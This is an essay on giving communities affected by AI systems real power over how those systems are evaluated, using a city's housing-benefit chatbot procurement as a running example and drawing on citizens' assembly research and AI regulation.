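# Giving Affected Communities Real Influence over AI Evaluation

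## What an AI evaluation decides, and what tokenism is

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system does and whether it causes harm. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of inputs with a method for scoring the outputs, which lets people compare systems. According to *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), people rely on benchmark results to design, procure and oversee AI systems. It therefore matters a great deal who designs the benchmarks. A system's affected community is the people who bear its consequences, whether or not they use it. They seldom have a say in what evaluators test or what counts as failure. Health researchers and the organisers of citizens' assemblies (groups of residents, selected by lot, who study an issue and make recommendations) have worked on giving affected people a say for much longer than AI evaluators have.

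### The chain of decisions

Every evaluation has a commissioner, meaning the company, agency or research team that sets it up and acts on its result. The commissioner, or someone working for it, decides which harms to test for and how to define them. Someone then writes the test cases, each pairing one input to the system with whatever is needed to judge the output. The commissioner also decides who scores the outputs, what score a system must reach before release, purchase or continued use (the pass mark), and what happens if it fails.

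Suppose a city is choosing between three chatbots, A, B and C, to advise people claiming housing benefit, a public payment that helps tenants on low incomes with their rent. The housing department could test only for false statements about the rules, or also for answers that scare eligible people out of claiming. It has to decide whether an answer that is true for most tenants but false for lodgers counts as false. It could take test cases from the official guidance or from real messages from claimants. The rater, who judges each answer, could be a benefits officer, a claimant or an automated judge, which is an AI model that scores another model's outputs. If a product fails, the city could reject it or just accept the supplier's promise to fix the problem later.

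These choices can reverse the ranking. Suppose the department runs 200 test cases, and A gets 12 wrong, B 20 and C 30. With a pass mark of 90 per cent, A and B pass and A comes first. But nine of A's wrong answers give tenants too late a deadline for challenging a refused claim, and a tenant who misses the deadline may lose the money and then the home. B makes that mistake twice. C never makes it, because it sends people with hard questions to a human adviser, which the department scored as a wrong answer. If the department tests for the risk of a missed deadline instead, C is the safest of the three and A the most dangerous, even though their answers have not changed.

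Published benchmarks often leave out this sort of difference. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or solely on pass-or-fail proportions, which give a missed deadline and a wrong office address the same weight. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels. The rest relied on the benchmark authors' own judgement or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason. Schwartz and colleagues observe that benchmarks also feed into minimum thresholds but rarely define what performance would be "adequate" for a given policy.

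### Define, build, apply

Social scientists have spent decades measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or media bias. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI evaluators face the same task and should use the same three-step procedure.

The evaluator first narrows a broad concept to an explicit definition and lists the observable signs that will count towards it. The evaluator then builds the instrument, which consists of the guidelines for raters, the scoring rules and any software that classifies outputs. The next step is to apply the instrument to a sample of outputs and obtain numbers. Wallach and colleagues add a validity check, in which the evaluator examines whether the numbers mean what the evaluator thinks they mean, and may return to the definition as a result.

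Their worked example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluator defines it by picking the groups and listing linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The evaluator then builds the instrument by recruiting raters and writing guidelines with examples and counterexamples. The raters count the patterns in a set of outputs. A disabled person who sees the list at the first step might object that it omits a familiar pattern, calling disabled people "inspirational". Making that objection takes no training in machine learning. If the same person were recruited later as a rater, they would be counting patterns from a list that omits this one.

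Yet lay participants (people who take part without professional expertise in AI or in the field under test) most often get the rater's job. One cause is that AI researchers, according to Wallach and colleagues, tend to go straight from the broad idea to the instrument. Outsiders then have no written definition to dispute, and the choices are built into classifiers and scoring rules that they find hard to engage with. Rating is also easy to split into small tasks, and crowdworkers are cheap. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026), a proposal for working with minoritised communities, describes a similar order in design work, where participation typically starts after others have defined the problem and set the success criteria. In the housing example, the department would be paying claimants to mark 200 answers against a guide that already treats C's referrals as errors.

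### Who writes the criteria today

A criterion is a stated condition that an output must meet, or a harm it must avoid, and a rubric is a list of criteria for scoring. In medicine, physicians often write and weigh the criteria. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark based on real consultations in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist a question. The researchers used eight language models to propose actions for 100 cases, and physicians helped condense the proposals into 4,249 options. Then 29 physicians rated the options, with three physicians per case, on a nine-point scale from clearly harmful to clearly beneficial. An automated judge compares a system's advice with these ratings. By this measure, following an AI model's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model.

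Most of that work needs physicians, because patients cannot be expected to know whether five days of an antibiotic is enough. The physicians also agreed closely with one another. But the instructions told them to rate only medical harm to the patient and to ignore financial harm. Wu and colleagues openly state this rule, which they took from an established method for judging whether treatment is appropriate. Still, medical training does not settle whether a scan that puts a patient into debt has harmed that patient. That is a question about what matters, and Wu and colleagues answered it for all 12,747 ratings with one line of instructions.

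Evaluations of products for the general public show a related gap. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (Mirhosseini and Sefidgar, November 2026) examined eight benchmarks for AI systems that answer questions about people's own health data, such as sleep or blood glucose. The designers of only two had consulted end users directly about the tasks. Of the 27,801 test cases that the researchers could sort by type, 99.5% asked for data analysis, most of it as simple as finding yesterday's step count. Hardly any concerned how to start tracking, what to do about faulty data, or what to change in daily life based on the results, although research on self-tracking shows that people need help at all of these stages. The review does not establish whether more consultation would have produced a better mix, but it shows that a benchmark can leave out much of the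 activity it is named after.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) invited experts, researchers and organisations to propose measures. A language model drafted candidate measures from the submissions and from existing benchmarks, and internal experts then decided which to revise, merge or remove. By contrast, *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk mental health conversations, included former or current patients, some with experience of AI support, on a ten-person panel with clinicians, researchers and two AI developers. The panel's first task was to define what a useful benchmark should measure, and it then drafted the rating questions.

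### Reasons for involving the people affected

Two arguments support such arrangements, and they do not ask for the same thing.

The scientific argument is that involvement produces better measurements. J. Nathan Matias, who founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, and Megan Price, who directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), wrote their paper because they kept meeting scientists who thought participation ethically right but feared that it would degrade the science. Matias and Price (2025), in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, propose engaging people with lived experience, the knowledge a person has from living with a condition, identity or situation, in design, data collection and interpretation. A summary of the paper, HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025), lists five ways in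 which this can help:

- People who disagree can commit to a shared test and accept its outcome, a condition the authors call equipoise.
- The public can catch a bad measure. Evaluators who use healthcare costs to stand for health will record an improvement when patients merely stop going to the doctor.
- People can help to explain why a system produces the outputs it does.
- They can correct biased inferences, as in work with the American Civil Liberties Union on a Pennsylvania screening tool that unfairly marked certain families as "high risk" in the welfare system.
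- They can help to interpret the findings.

In Chicago, a court forced the police department to release the text of complaints against officers, where previously it had published only its own summaries. The Invisible Institute, a non-profit, brought together hundreds of volunteers to read and categorise some of the complaints, and their labels were used to train a model that sorted the rest. HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* reports that the volunteers identified sexual assaults and rapes that the police had recorded as something more routine, such as an improper search. They also noticed how many complaints concerned missing persons, which led to a separate, prize-winning investigation.

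This is good evidence that who labels the data can change the finding, but weaker evidence that lived experience in particular makes a difference. The volunteers' labels replaced those of the police, who had an interest in milder labels, and disinterested lawyers might have caught the same assaults. The lawyers probably would not have noticed the missing persons, though, because nobody had asked about them.

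The other argument is that, in fairness, people who bear a system's risks should have authority over the test that decides whether it is used on them. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a set of principles for evaluating AI in healthcare, takes a strong form of this position. It calls for community members to hold "genuine decision-making authority" over criteria, success metrics and deployment, and rejects the word "stakeholders" for people whom evaluators only consult.

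If the housing department only wants better measurement, it can interview claimants, learn about the deadlines, fix its criteria and keep every decision for itself. Interviews are not enough for fairness, which gives claimants a claim to decide even when their choices don't change the test's accuracy. A commissioner that says its aim is fairness but only runs interviews has promised more than it delivers.

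### Tokenism and the ladder

*Using qualitative Health Research methods to improve patient and public involvement* (Rolfe, Ramsden and colleagues, 2018) describes tokenism as a situation in which patients take part in health research but their suggestions have little influence on how it is done. More generally, tokenism is visible participation that cannot change the outcome.

The classic account of tokenism comes from town planning. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation, published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation", which ranks arrangements on eight rungs by how much power they give citizens.

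| Rung, from the bottom | Arnstein's grouping | What it could mean for the housing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Non-participation | Claimants sit on a panel whose only use is to appear in the press release |
| Therapy | Non-participation | Sessions aim to cure claimants of their distrust of chatbots |
| Informing | Tokenism | The city announces which chatbot it will test, and how |
| Consultation | Tokenism | Claimants fill in a survey, with no assurance that anyone will act on it |
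| Placation | Tokenism | Two claimants join a panel of twelve and lose every vote |
| Partnership | Citizen power | Claimants and officials must agree on the criteria |
| Delegated power | Citizen power | Claimants have the deciding say on the criteria |
| Citizen control | Citizen power | A claimants' organisation runs the evaluation |

Arnstein's test is whether citizens can make their views count, regardless of the commissioner's good intentions. She therefore classed even honest information and sincere consultation as tokenism.

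A single ladder of participation works poorly when an evaluation involves a series of decisions. Claimants could decide which harms to test, be surveyed about the test cases, and have no say on the pass mark. No one rung describes that arrangement, and a commissioner could truthfully advertise the highest one reached. Later frameworks assess the dimensions of participation separately. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) uses one by Delgado and colleagues that covers the goal of participation, its scope (who takes part), its form, and its stakes (what is open to decision). The paper applies it to Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which the AI company Anthropic invited about 1,000 US adults to propose and vote on principles for a language model. The project does fairly well on goal and scope, since it recruited a representative sample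 to bring the model closer to public values. It does badly on stakes, because participants could not see how their votes would change the model's behaviour after a complicated training process, and they had little say over whether the company built the model or what other data went into it.

### Participation that lends legitimacy

Critics also argue that this kind of participation can do harm, because it makes a system look publicly approved without changing it. Suresh and colleagues draw on Sloane and colleagues, who warn of "participation-washing" and distinguish three things called participation. People may supply work, such as training data, often without consent or pay. They may give their views in a one-off focus group. Or they may have a lasting relationship with the developers and help decide whether the system should be built at all, which Sloane and colleagues call participation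 as justice. Birhane and colleagues make a similar criticism and judge projects by whether they last, empower participants and give them something in return.

This criticism bears directly on the first benefit that Matias and Price claim. If a shared test leads people to accept its outcome, a commissioner who wants acceptance has a reason to stage one. A genuine shared test differs from a staged one because it also binds the commissioner. If claimants agree in advance to live with the result but the city remains free to buy chatbot A whatever the test finds, the claimants have been tricked.

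Part of the difficulty with general-purpose models is structural. Foundation models, the large models on which developers build many different products, are meant for an almost unlimited range of uses, so nobody can predict which communities they will affect or how. Suresh and colleagues conclude that there is a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far any community can shape such a model directly. In the usual method of improving models with human feedback, for example, participants compare pairs of outputs against aims the developer has already set. Suresh and colleagues see more room for community influence at two levels above the model, in the shared rules and infrastructure of a field such as clinical care and in specific applications.

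The housing chatbot is a specific application with a known purpose and a known group of people at risk, so claimants could have real influence over it. That influence would still be limited, because the city is buying finished products and cannot retrain the underlying models. If A, B and C all run on the same model and share a defect, claimants who can only rank the three can do nothing about it. They would need the power to reject all three.

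## Agreeing in advance what participants can decide

For claimants to have the power to reject all three chatbots, the city has to grant it in writing before it recruits anyone. It does this in the mandate, which states what participants may decide and what the commissioner must do with the result. The mandate sets out the question, who may widen it, how much power participants have over each decision, when the commissioner must reply, and the commissioner's duty to give reasons for a refusal.

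A commissioner that writes the mandate after learning what participants want can limit its promises to what suits it. People also need to see the terms before they agree to give their time. Most of the evidence on mandates comes from citizens' assemblies, and much of it is discouraging. CAST's *Using citizens’ assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a British research centre's review of national climate assemblies, concludes that few have had a clear effect on policy, partly because they lacked a clear political mandate.

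### The question, and who may widen it

The question should concern a decision that the commissioner is about to make. Smith's *Ensuring citizens' assemblies land* describes assemblies that met just after the authority had agreed a new policy, and an official who first heard of an assembly when its recommendations arrived. In the housing example, the city should settle the mandate before it invites bids. Public buyers commonly have to publish their selection criteria with the tender and then keep to them, so criteria set by a panel that starts work later may have no legal force.

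A very broad question can also lead to recommendations that are vague or outside the government's powers. In 2020 and 2021, Scotland's Climate Assembly asked 106 residents how the country should change to tackle the climate emergency effectively and fairly. They made 81 recommendations. In the master's thesis *Can climate assemblies lead to more ambitious climate policy?*, Einhauser (2025) found that 36 of these were wholly or partly outside the Scottish Government's powers. Many were also vague, and an interviewee called the result "quite a long shopping list".

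But a narrow question lets the commissioner keep awkward matters out. If the department asks which chatbot is most accurate, claimants have no place to say that an accurate answer can still frighten people out of applying, or that the city should buy none of the three. CAST lists the choice of question among the ways sponsors steer an assembly.

One solution is to start with a narrow question and let participants widen it. The Irish parliament gave its citizens' assembly five topics, with climate change last and only one weekend to discuss it. Members asked for more time, and the organisers moved the topic forward and gave it two weekends (Duvic-Paoli, 2022, *Re-imagining the Making of Climate Law and Policy in Citizens’ Assemblies*).

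East Belgium, the country's small German-speaking region, has put such a power into law. Since 2019 its parliament has had a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 former citizens' assembly members, which picks topics and convenes a new assembly for each. *Le Parlement de la Communauté germanophone comme laboratoire de participation citoyenne* (Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps, 2024) covers the first two rounds. The public proposed 23 topics. The Council dropped ten because they fell outside the region's powers or were too tied to one place or person. It put the rest to the public, and only two got the required 100 signatures. One was about care workers, and the Council widened it to include the people who receive care. A health ministry worried about staffing might not have made that change.

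Participants also need to know the limits on what they can decide. According to Gebauer and colleagues, members of East Belgium's assemblies received no information about the region's legal powers or its existing policies. Of their 45 recommendations, nine asked for something that the authorities said they already had. The Council has since decided to give members an information booklet. A mandate can provide some of this information by listing what the commissioner cannot change. The housing department, for instance, cannot rewrite national benefit rules.

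### Comment, add, veto, approve

An evaluation is a series of decisions, so the mandate should state how much power participants have over each one. Four levels of power cover most cases, and they differ in what happens when participants and evaluators disagree.

A power to comment lets participants give their view, but the commissioner is free to ignore it. Amsterdam went ahead with a pilot of Smart Check, a model for detecting welfare fraud, over the objections of an advisory council that included benefit recipients. A power to add lets participants include a harm or a test case that the commissioner cannot remove, although they cannot remove anything themselves. A veto lets them stop a proposal, but it goes ahead if they say nothing. If the commissioner needs their approval, the proposal cannot go ahead until they give it.

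The last two powers are strong and can backfire. If claimants veto every chatbot, the city keeps its present service, perhaps a telephone line with a two-hour queue. The claimants who suffer most from that queue may not be on the panel. A mandate that grants a veto should therefore specify what happens after a veto, and the panel should know how well the present service performs before it votes. A required approval also needs a way to resolve deadlock, or either side can block the project by refusing to agree.

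### A mandate for the housing chatbot

The city might give a panel of claimants the following mandate.

1. The panel will answer this question: which of chatbots A, B and C, if any, may advise people claiming housing benefit in this city?
2. By a two-thirds vote, the panel may widen the question to any other effect of the chatbots on claimants. Neither the panel nor the department can change the benefit rules, which are national law.
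3. The department needs the panel's approval for the list of harms and for the pass mark on each harm. If they have not agreed after eight weeks, a mediator whom both sides chose at the start will decide.
4. The panel may add up to 100 test cases. The department may correct factual errors in them but may not remove them.
5. The panel may comment on the statistical method and on the price. The department will explain in plain language how each choice of method affects the risk of missing a harm.
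6. The panel may veto any chatbot that misses a pass mark. If it vetoes all three, the city will buy none of them and will keep its telephone advisers.
7. The head of housing will reply in public to every other recommendation within six weeks, and will accept it, accept it with changes, or refuse it. The head will give reasons for every change and every refusal. If the department says that it already does what the panel asks, it will name the policy and its date.
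8. The panel will state publicly whether each change keeps the purpose of its recommendation.
9. The city will sign no contract until it has published the reply. A year later the head of housing will report to the panel at a public meeting.

The mandate gives claimants a lot of power over harms and pass marks but very little over statistics. Some claimants would want more than a right to comment on the price, because money spent on a chatbot can't be spent on advisers. The record of citizens' assemblies suggests which of the mandate's promises are likely to be kept.

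### France and the value of a strong promise

President Emmanuel Macron announced the French Citizens' Convention for Climate in 2019, after the Yellow Vest protests against higher fuel taxes. Its 150 members, drawn by lot, had to propose ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". Duvic-Paoli reports that Macron promised the outcome would go "without filter" to a referendum or a parliamentary vote, or into a decree. The members approved 149 measures. According to *Deliberating on Climate Action*, an account by researchers who observed the debates, Macron committed to 146 of them.

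Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, found that the government had implemented 20% of the convention's recommendations and another 51% in a modified form, which is more than most observers had assumed. The researchers also looked for cherry-picking, in which an authority adopts the proposals that fit its existing plans and drops the others. They found that the government had been selective, preferring incentives to regulation and responding more to detailed proposals than to general ones. But the members had also put some new ideas on the agenda, since a number of their recommendations had not been part of the established political debate before the convention met.

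Officials can adopt a detailed proposal more easily than a general aim, and they find it harder to claim that they have already done it. However, members may have worked out in most detail the ideas that their expert advisers thought feasible, in which case the detail itself mattered less than it seems. If the housing panel says only that "the chatbot should be careful about deadlines", the department can easily agree and then ignore it. The department could test a more specific requirement, such as "The chatbot must give the correct deadline for challenging a refusal, or send the claimant to an adviser."

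Whether the French result is a success depends on how one counts the 51% of recommendations that were modified. The convention influenced policy in 71% of cases if they count as influence, but in only 20% if they don't. Almost any change can count as a modification. *Nástroje deliberativní demokracie*, a Czech diploma thesis on selected French proposals, found that most had been changed in ways that limited their original intent.

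Gebauer and colleagues used a better way to count in East Belgium, separating changes that kept a recommendation's aim from those that altered it. The authorities accepted eight of the 45 recommendations unchanged and supported seven more with minor changes, such as giving the job to a different body. They also expressed support for another 11, but changed the aim considerably or only took the recommendation as inspiration for something else. For example, one assembly wanted several forms of nurse training that students could switch between, but the authorities proposed easier entry for people who already had a care qualification. The success rate is 18% if only unchanged recommendations count, 33% if those with minor changes also count, and 58% if all three groups do.

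The middle figure seems the fairest. Officials normally change the means of a recommendation, and often improve it, since they know things that participants do not. But an authority that changes the aim has refused the recommendation, even if it claims to support it. Suppose the panel recommends that no claimant should lose money because of a wrong deadline. The department could meet this in a way the panel never thought of, by adding a fixed, lawyer-checked text on deadlines to the chatbot. Or it could ask the supplier to display a warning that answers may contain mistakes. Both are modifications, but the warning protects the city and leaves the claimant with the loss. Under the mandate, the panel must say which kind of change has been made, because the department has an obvious interest in the answer.

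### Six assemblies compared

France's record looks less impressive, and the other countries' records much worse, when researchers ask whether the government would have made the same decision anyway. In *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?*, Pfeffer (2026) reports that he and his colleagues compared 488 recommendations from climate assemblies in Austria, France, Germany, Scotland, the United Kingdom and Berlin. They used more than 400 documents and 76 expert interviews and surveys. About two-thirds of the recommendations went further than existing policy, and only one fell short of it.

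In France, one in three recommendations changed a decision, though the government had often weakened them first. The researchers found minimal impact in two of the other cases and no impact in three. The authorities had ignored or rejected about six in ten of the recommendations that had no impact. The rest added little to what the authorities already had or planned.

Pfeffer attributes the difference to the strength of the French mandate and the political leadership behind it. Macron presented the convention as a partner in government and told ministers to draft legislation from its proposals. Lawyers helped its members write proposals the state could adopt. The other assemblies had only advisory or advocacy roles. Germany's was a civil-society initiative with no formal link to the state, and Britain's answered to parliamentary committees and lacked the government's support.

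This evidence supports writing a strong mandate, but it relies heavily on France, where months of earlier street protests and intense media attention also made proposals harder to drop. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of the promise from the effect of that pressure. A housing department that copies the promise will not have the protests, so it needs another reason to keep its word. The model mandate provides one by barring the city from signing the contract until it has replied.

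The French promise was also too large. Macron could send a bill to parliament "without filter" but could not make parliament pass it unchanged. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*, calls the convention a cautionary tale about a state making a promise it cannot keep. Pfeffer notes that the assembly with by far the most influence also caused the most public discontent, because people judged it against the promise. The housing department should check with its lawyers and finance officers that it can honour a veto before it offers one. A firm right to approve the list of harms is better than a promise to "implement the panel's findings" if the city's legal team later withdraws that promise.

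### What a duty to reply can do

Scotland's government had a legal duty to respond to its assembly. It responded with a 162-page document and sent ministers to answer questions at an extra weekend. Yet in a thesis, Einhauser could not identify a policy effect from any of the 81 recommendations, including the 64 that went further than existing policy. Einhauser found no impact from 62 of them, and the evidence on the other 19 was too uncertain to tell.

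The thesis is limited because one person coded the recommendations and only six people agreed to an interview, most of them from the bodies that ran or supported the assembly. The thesis also found signs that the assembly as a whole had a general influence on a power-sharing agreement between parties and a strategy on heating buildings. Still, people who had worked on the assembly had an incentive to claim successes for it, and several could name none.

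The government's reply helps to explain this. According to Einhauser, it took up few of the recommendations but rarely rejected any outright. Instead, it presented similar existing or planned policies as progress. A duty to respond is easy to satisfy this way, so the housing mandate limits the department to three answers and requires the date of any policy it says it already has.

Responsibility was unclear as well. The Scottish Parliament had called for the assembly, but the government had to run it and respond to it. An interviewee said of the officials in charge, "This was not their idea." Ministers in other departments had to respond to recommendations they had not expected. The assembly's secretariat kept up the pressure for a year, but nobody took over when it closed. A member of that secretariat suggested setting rules in advance for the government's reply, such as how much detail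 or justification it must give.

Under East Belgium's rules, the assemblies have no decision-making power, but parliament must debate each recommendation and give an opinion on it, as Clarenne explains in *The German-language citizens’ dialogue from a legal perspective*. Gebauer and colleagues describe three public meetings. At the first, members present their recommendations. Four to six weeks later, politicians give their views on the recommendations and say whether they can carry them out. After another year, the politicians report what has happened, and in the meantime the Citizens' Council can question ministers and committees.

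The assemblies have had modest results. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) credits them with easier access to low-income housing, seats for residents' relatives on the boards of assisted-living facilities, and a ban on smartphones in schools. An assembly proposed a partial ban in 2022, and a later group argued for a total one, which took effect in 2025. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, an article on a website that promotes such assemblies, reports that parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, either whole or in modified form. It does not say how many were modified, so the figure has the same weakness as the French 71%.

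Nobody has compared East Belgium with a similar region that has no duty to reply, so it is unknown how much of this success is due to the law. The region is small, and its parliament, which created the assemblies itself, may have been more willing to listen. The law also has a gap, because it requires reasons only when parliament decides not to follow a recommendation. The final reports did explain modifications, but a less willing authority could call a refusal a modification and give no reasons. The housing mandate requires reasons for both refusals and modifications.

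### Selective adoption in Spain

A commissioner who replies publicly to proposals can still accept the easy ones and refuse the rest. The best evidence on this comes from Spanish local government. In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2018) analysed 571 proposals from 39 local processes that took place in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid between 2007 and 2011. By 2014 the authorities had fully implemented 36 per cent, modified or partly implemented about 32 per cent, and rejected or never acted on the remaining 32 per cent or so. If officials accepted a proposal and then did nothing, the researchers counted it as rejected.

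The authorities did not choose at random. The table gives Font and colleagues' estimates of the chance of each outcome after accounting for the other factors.

| Type of proposal | Rejected | Fully implemented |
|---|---|---|
| In line with existing policy | 24% | 42% |
| Challenges existing policy | 40% | 26% |
| Low cost | 21% | 49% |
| High cost | 44% | 24% |
| Full support from both politicians and officials | 20% | 46% |
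| Weaker support, or support from only one group | 50% | 17% |
| From a participatory budget | 19% | 51% |
| From another kind of process | 36% | 30% |

A council has good reasons to prefer cheap proposals, and some of the expensive ones were probably bad. But proposals were also more likely to get through if they fit existing policy or already had support within the council, which is worrying for anyone who wants participants to change a commissioner's mind. The figures on support are somewhat uncertain because part of the information came from interviews held three to seven years after the event, when officials knew which proposals had succeeded.

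Participatory budgets did better. Residents decide how to spend a sum of money that the authority has typically set aside before they start. The authority therefore commits itself before it knows what people will choose, and it has fewer chances to change a proposal afterwards. These proposals may also have been simpler to carry out, although the estimate adjusts for cost. An evaluation can copy this arrangement. The housing department could reserve money for the panel's 100 test cases, and for an outside tester to run them, before the panel writes any. If it waits, it may reject the cases most likely to embarrass its favourite product on the grounds that they are too expensive.

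The Spanish figures are also a reason to bring officials in early. The people who will run the chatbot contract should review and agree to the draft mandate, since they can quietly undermine a promise that only their director has made. But they might use that review to remove every power that could inconvenience them.

### Value judgements and technical ones

The housing mandate gives claimants the deciding say on harms and pass marks but only a right to comment on statistics, because lay participants have as much standing as anyone to judge what matters, while measurement takes training. A statistician cannot calculate whether losing a home is ten times or a hundred times worse than waiting a week for an answer. Duvic-Paoli says governments generally use citizens' assemblies for three kinds of problem: dilemmas about values, complex problems that require trade-offs, and long-term issues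 that electoral politics handles badly. Deciding what counts as harm, and how much risk of it is acceptable, fits the first two well.

Tests of dangerous technical capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, are at the other extreme. Test designers have to know which steps in making the weapon are hard and what help would make them easier, and much of that knowledge has to stay secret. A lay panel could not tell a good test from a bad one, and its approval would only make the test look more trustworthy than it is. The panel could still discuss how large an increase in risk would justify withholding the model, because everyone would bear that risk and biologists have no special authority over how much of it other people should accept.

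Lay participants can set the pass mark, provided the panel first sees the error rate for human staff. Some people would keep even this decision from them, arguing that people who have just heard about a frightening harm will ask for zero risk, which no product can guarantee and no human adviser achieves. This is a serious objection, because if the city's own staff give a wrong deadline in two calls out of a hundred, a pass mark of zero errors could keep a worse service in place. Experts have biases too. A benefits officer may consider a 2% error rate normal because it is the rate in their own office.

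The climate assemblies are some evidence that lay people can judge complex matters, though weaker evidence than their advocates suggest. Members who had time and expert help made proposals that were mostly more ambitious than government policy. Einhauser takes the Scottish results as a sign that lay citizens can contribute meaningfully to difficult policy. But more ambitious proposals are not necessarily right, and Pfeffer acknowledges that his team's three-point scale of ambition did not measure how much a proposal would reduce emissions.

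Technical choices also contain value judgements, which is a good argument against leaving them to experts. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that because scientists can never be certain of a hypothesis, they must decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We need stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

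The number of test cases is a decision of this kind. Suppose chatbot B is asked 50 questions about deadlines, chosen at random from those that claimants ask, and answers them all correctly. If a system makes no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases, one can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*, which here is 6%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the department needs about 300 cases without an error. If it lets claimants set a limit of 1% and then decides on technical grounds to test only 50 cases, it has overruled them, possibly without anyone noticing.

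Claimants need to know when a technical choice changes the risk they agreed to, and they need the power to reopen the pass mark when it does. Having them approve every formula would be excessive. The housing mandate gives them the explanation but not the power to reopen the mark, and the city should add that power.

### What law and standards require

The main legal texts and standards give affected communities a hearing at most, and none of them gives communities power over an evaluation.

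Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires public bodies and private providers of public services to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. The same duty applies to firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. All of these organisations must describe the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to those groups, and the arrangements for human oversight and complaints, and then notify a supervisory authority. The article does not require them to consult anyone. A recital, which is an explanatory passage that creates no duty by itself, suggests that they could involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate.

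The Act originally set this duty to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in some cases until December 2027. The duty might not apply to the housing chatbot at all. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, and a chatbot that only explains the rules may not count as one.

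The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a non-binding method called HUDERIA that goes further on participation. Its AI committee adopted the method in November 2024 to guide governments and companies in assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Stakeholder engagement is one of the method's main components, but the assessors choose the form it takes and make the decision themselves. The Council's AI treaty binds the states that ratify it, but they have to take account of the views of people whose rights may be affected only "where appropriate".

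The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Organisations that follow it should have a way to collect and use feedback from outside the development team. They should also consult affected communities about assessments "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", which lets each organisation decide how much consultation it needs.

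Federal agencies have firmer instructions. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memos, one on using AI and one on buying it, replacing memos from 2024. For high-impact uses, the memo on use directs agencies to seek feedback from end users and the public where appropriate, and to take it into account. The 2024 version told them to consult affected communities, including underserved ones. The new wording is looser, because the people a system affects are often not its users. For example, the end user may be a caseworker, using a tool that decides whether someone else keeps their benefit. Neither memo binds a city spending its own money.

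## Choosing who takes part, and on what terms

The mandate gives a panel of claimants power over the list of harms, but the panel will probably leave out any harm that none of its members has encountered. The department therefore has to choose the panel's members as carefully as it sets the panel's powers.

### Finding the people affected

A chatbot's users are easy to find, but the other people it affects are not. *Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that helps child welfare agencies decide where to place a child. Caseworkers use the software, but the placements affect foster children and foster families.

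The housing department can find such people by tracing the effects of one wrong answer, such as chatbot A's late deadline. If a tenant loses her benefit, her landlord goes unpaid, her children may have to change schools, and an advice charity takes on her case, though only the tenant used the chatbot.

This method still misses people who never got an answer. If the chatbot scares someone out of applying, the department has no record of a claim. People who don't go online will suffer if the city cuts its telephone line to pay for the chatbot. *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society* (Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of computing researchers, community members and their advocates. Participants described older Black adults without internet access who missed information about Covid vaccines because it appeared only online, and a deaf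 woman who could check her place on a kidney transplant list only by phone. An emailed invitation to join the panel would miss many of the same people.

Not everyone affected by the chatbot needs a vote. Landlords have a real interest in it, but that interest sometimes conflicts with their tenants', and landlords have less to lose. The department could hear landlords and charities as witnesses and reserve the votes for people whose homes are at risk.

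### By lot, by experience, or through organisations

Citizens' assemblies recruit by lottery from the whole population. This makes it hard for the commissioner to pick friendly members, and it suits questions in which every resident has a stake, such as how much the city should spend on advice. It works badly when the people at risk are a small minority. If 5% of adults in the city claim housing benefit, a panel of 24 drawn from all adults will contain about one claimant on average and has a 29% chance of containing none.

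The department could instead draw lots among claimants. It could also stratify the draw by setting a number of places for each group and drawing separately within it, as researchers did for a trial of patient involvement in Quebec. But a lottery only determines who is invited. People with free time and confidence are more likely to accept, and stratifying by age or income does not correct for differences in confidence.

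A second method is to recruit people with lived experience directly. This brings in far more relevant knowledge per person, but the volunteers are often unrepresentative. In *Public Involvement in the Evaluation of Local Government Public Health Interventions*, Wort, Robinson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 members of the public who had helped evaluate British council schemes or sat on the programme's boards. Eight were retired, nine were White British, and only one was in paid employment. The interviewees may differ from the volunteers who were not interviewed, but a housing panel with this makeup would know little about claiming benefit while working irregular shifts.

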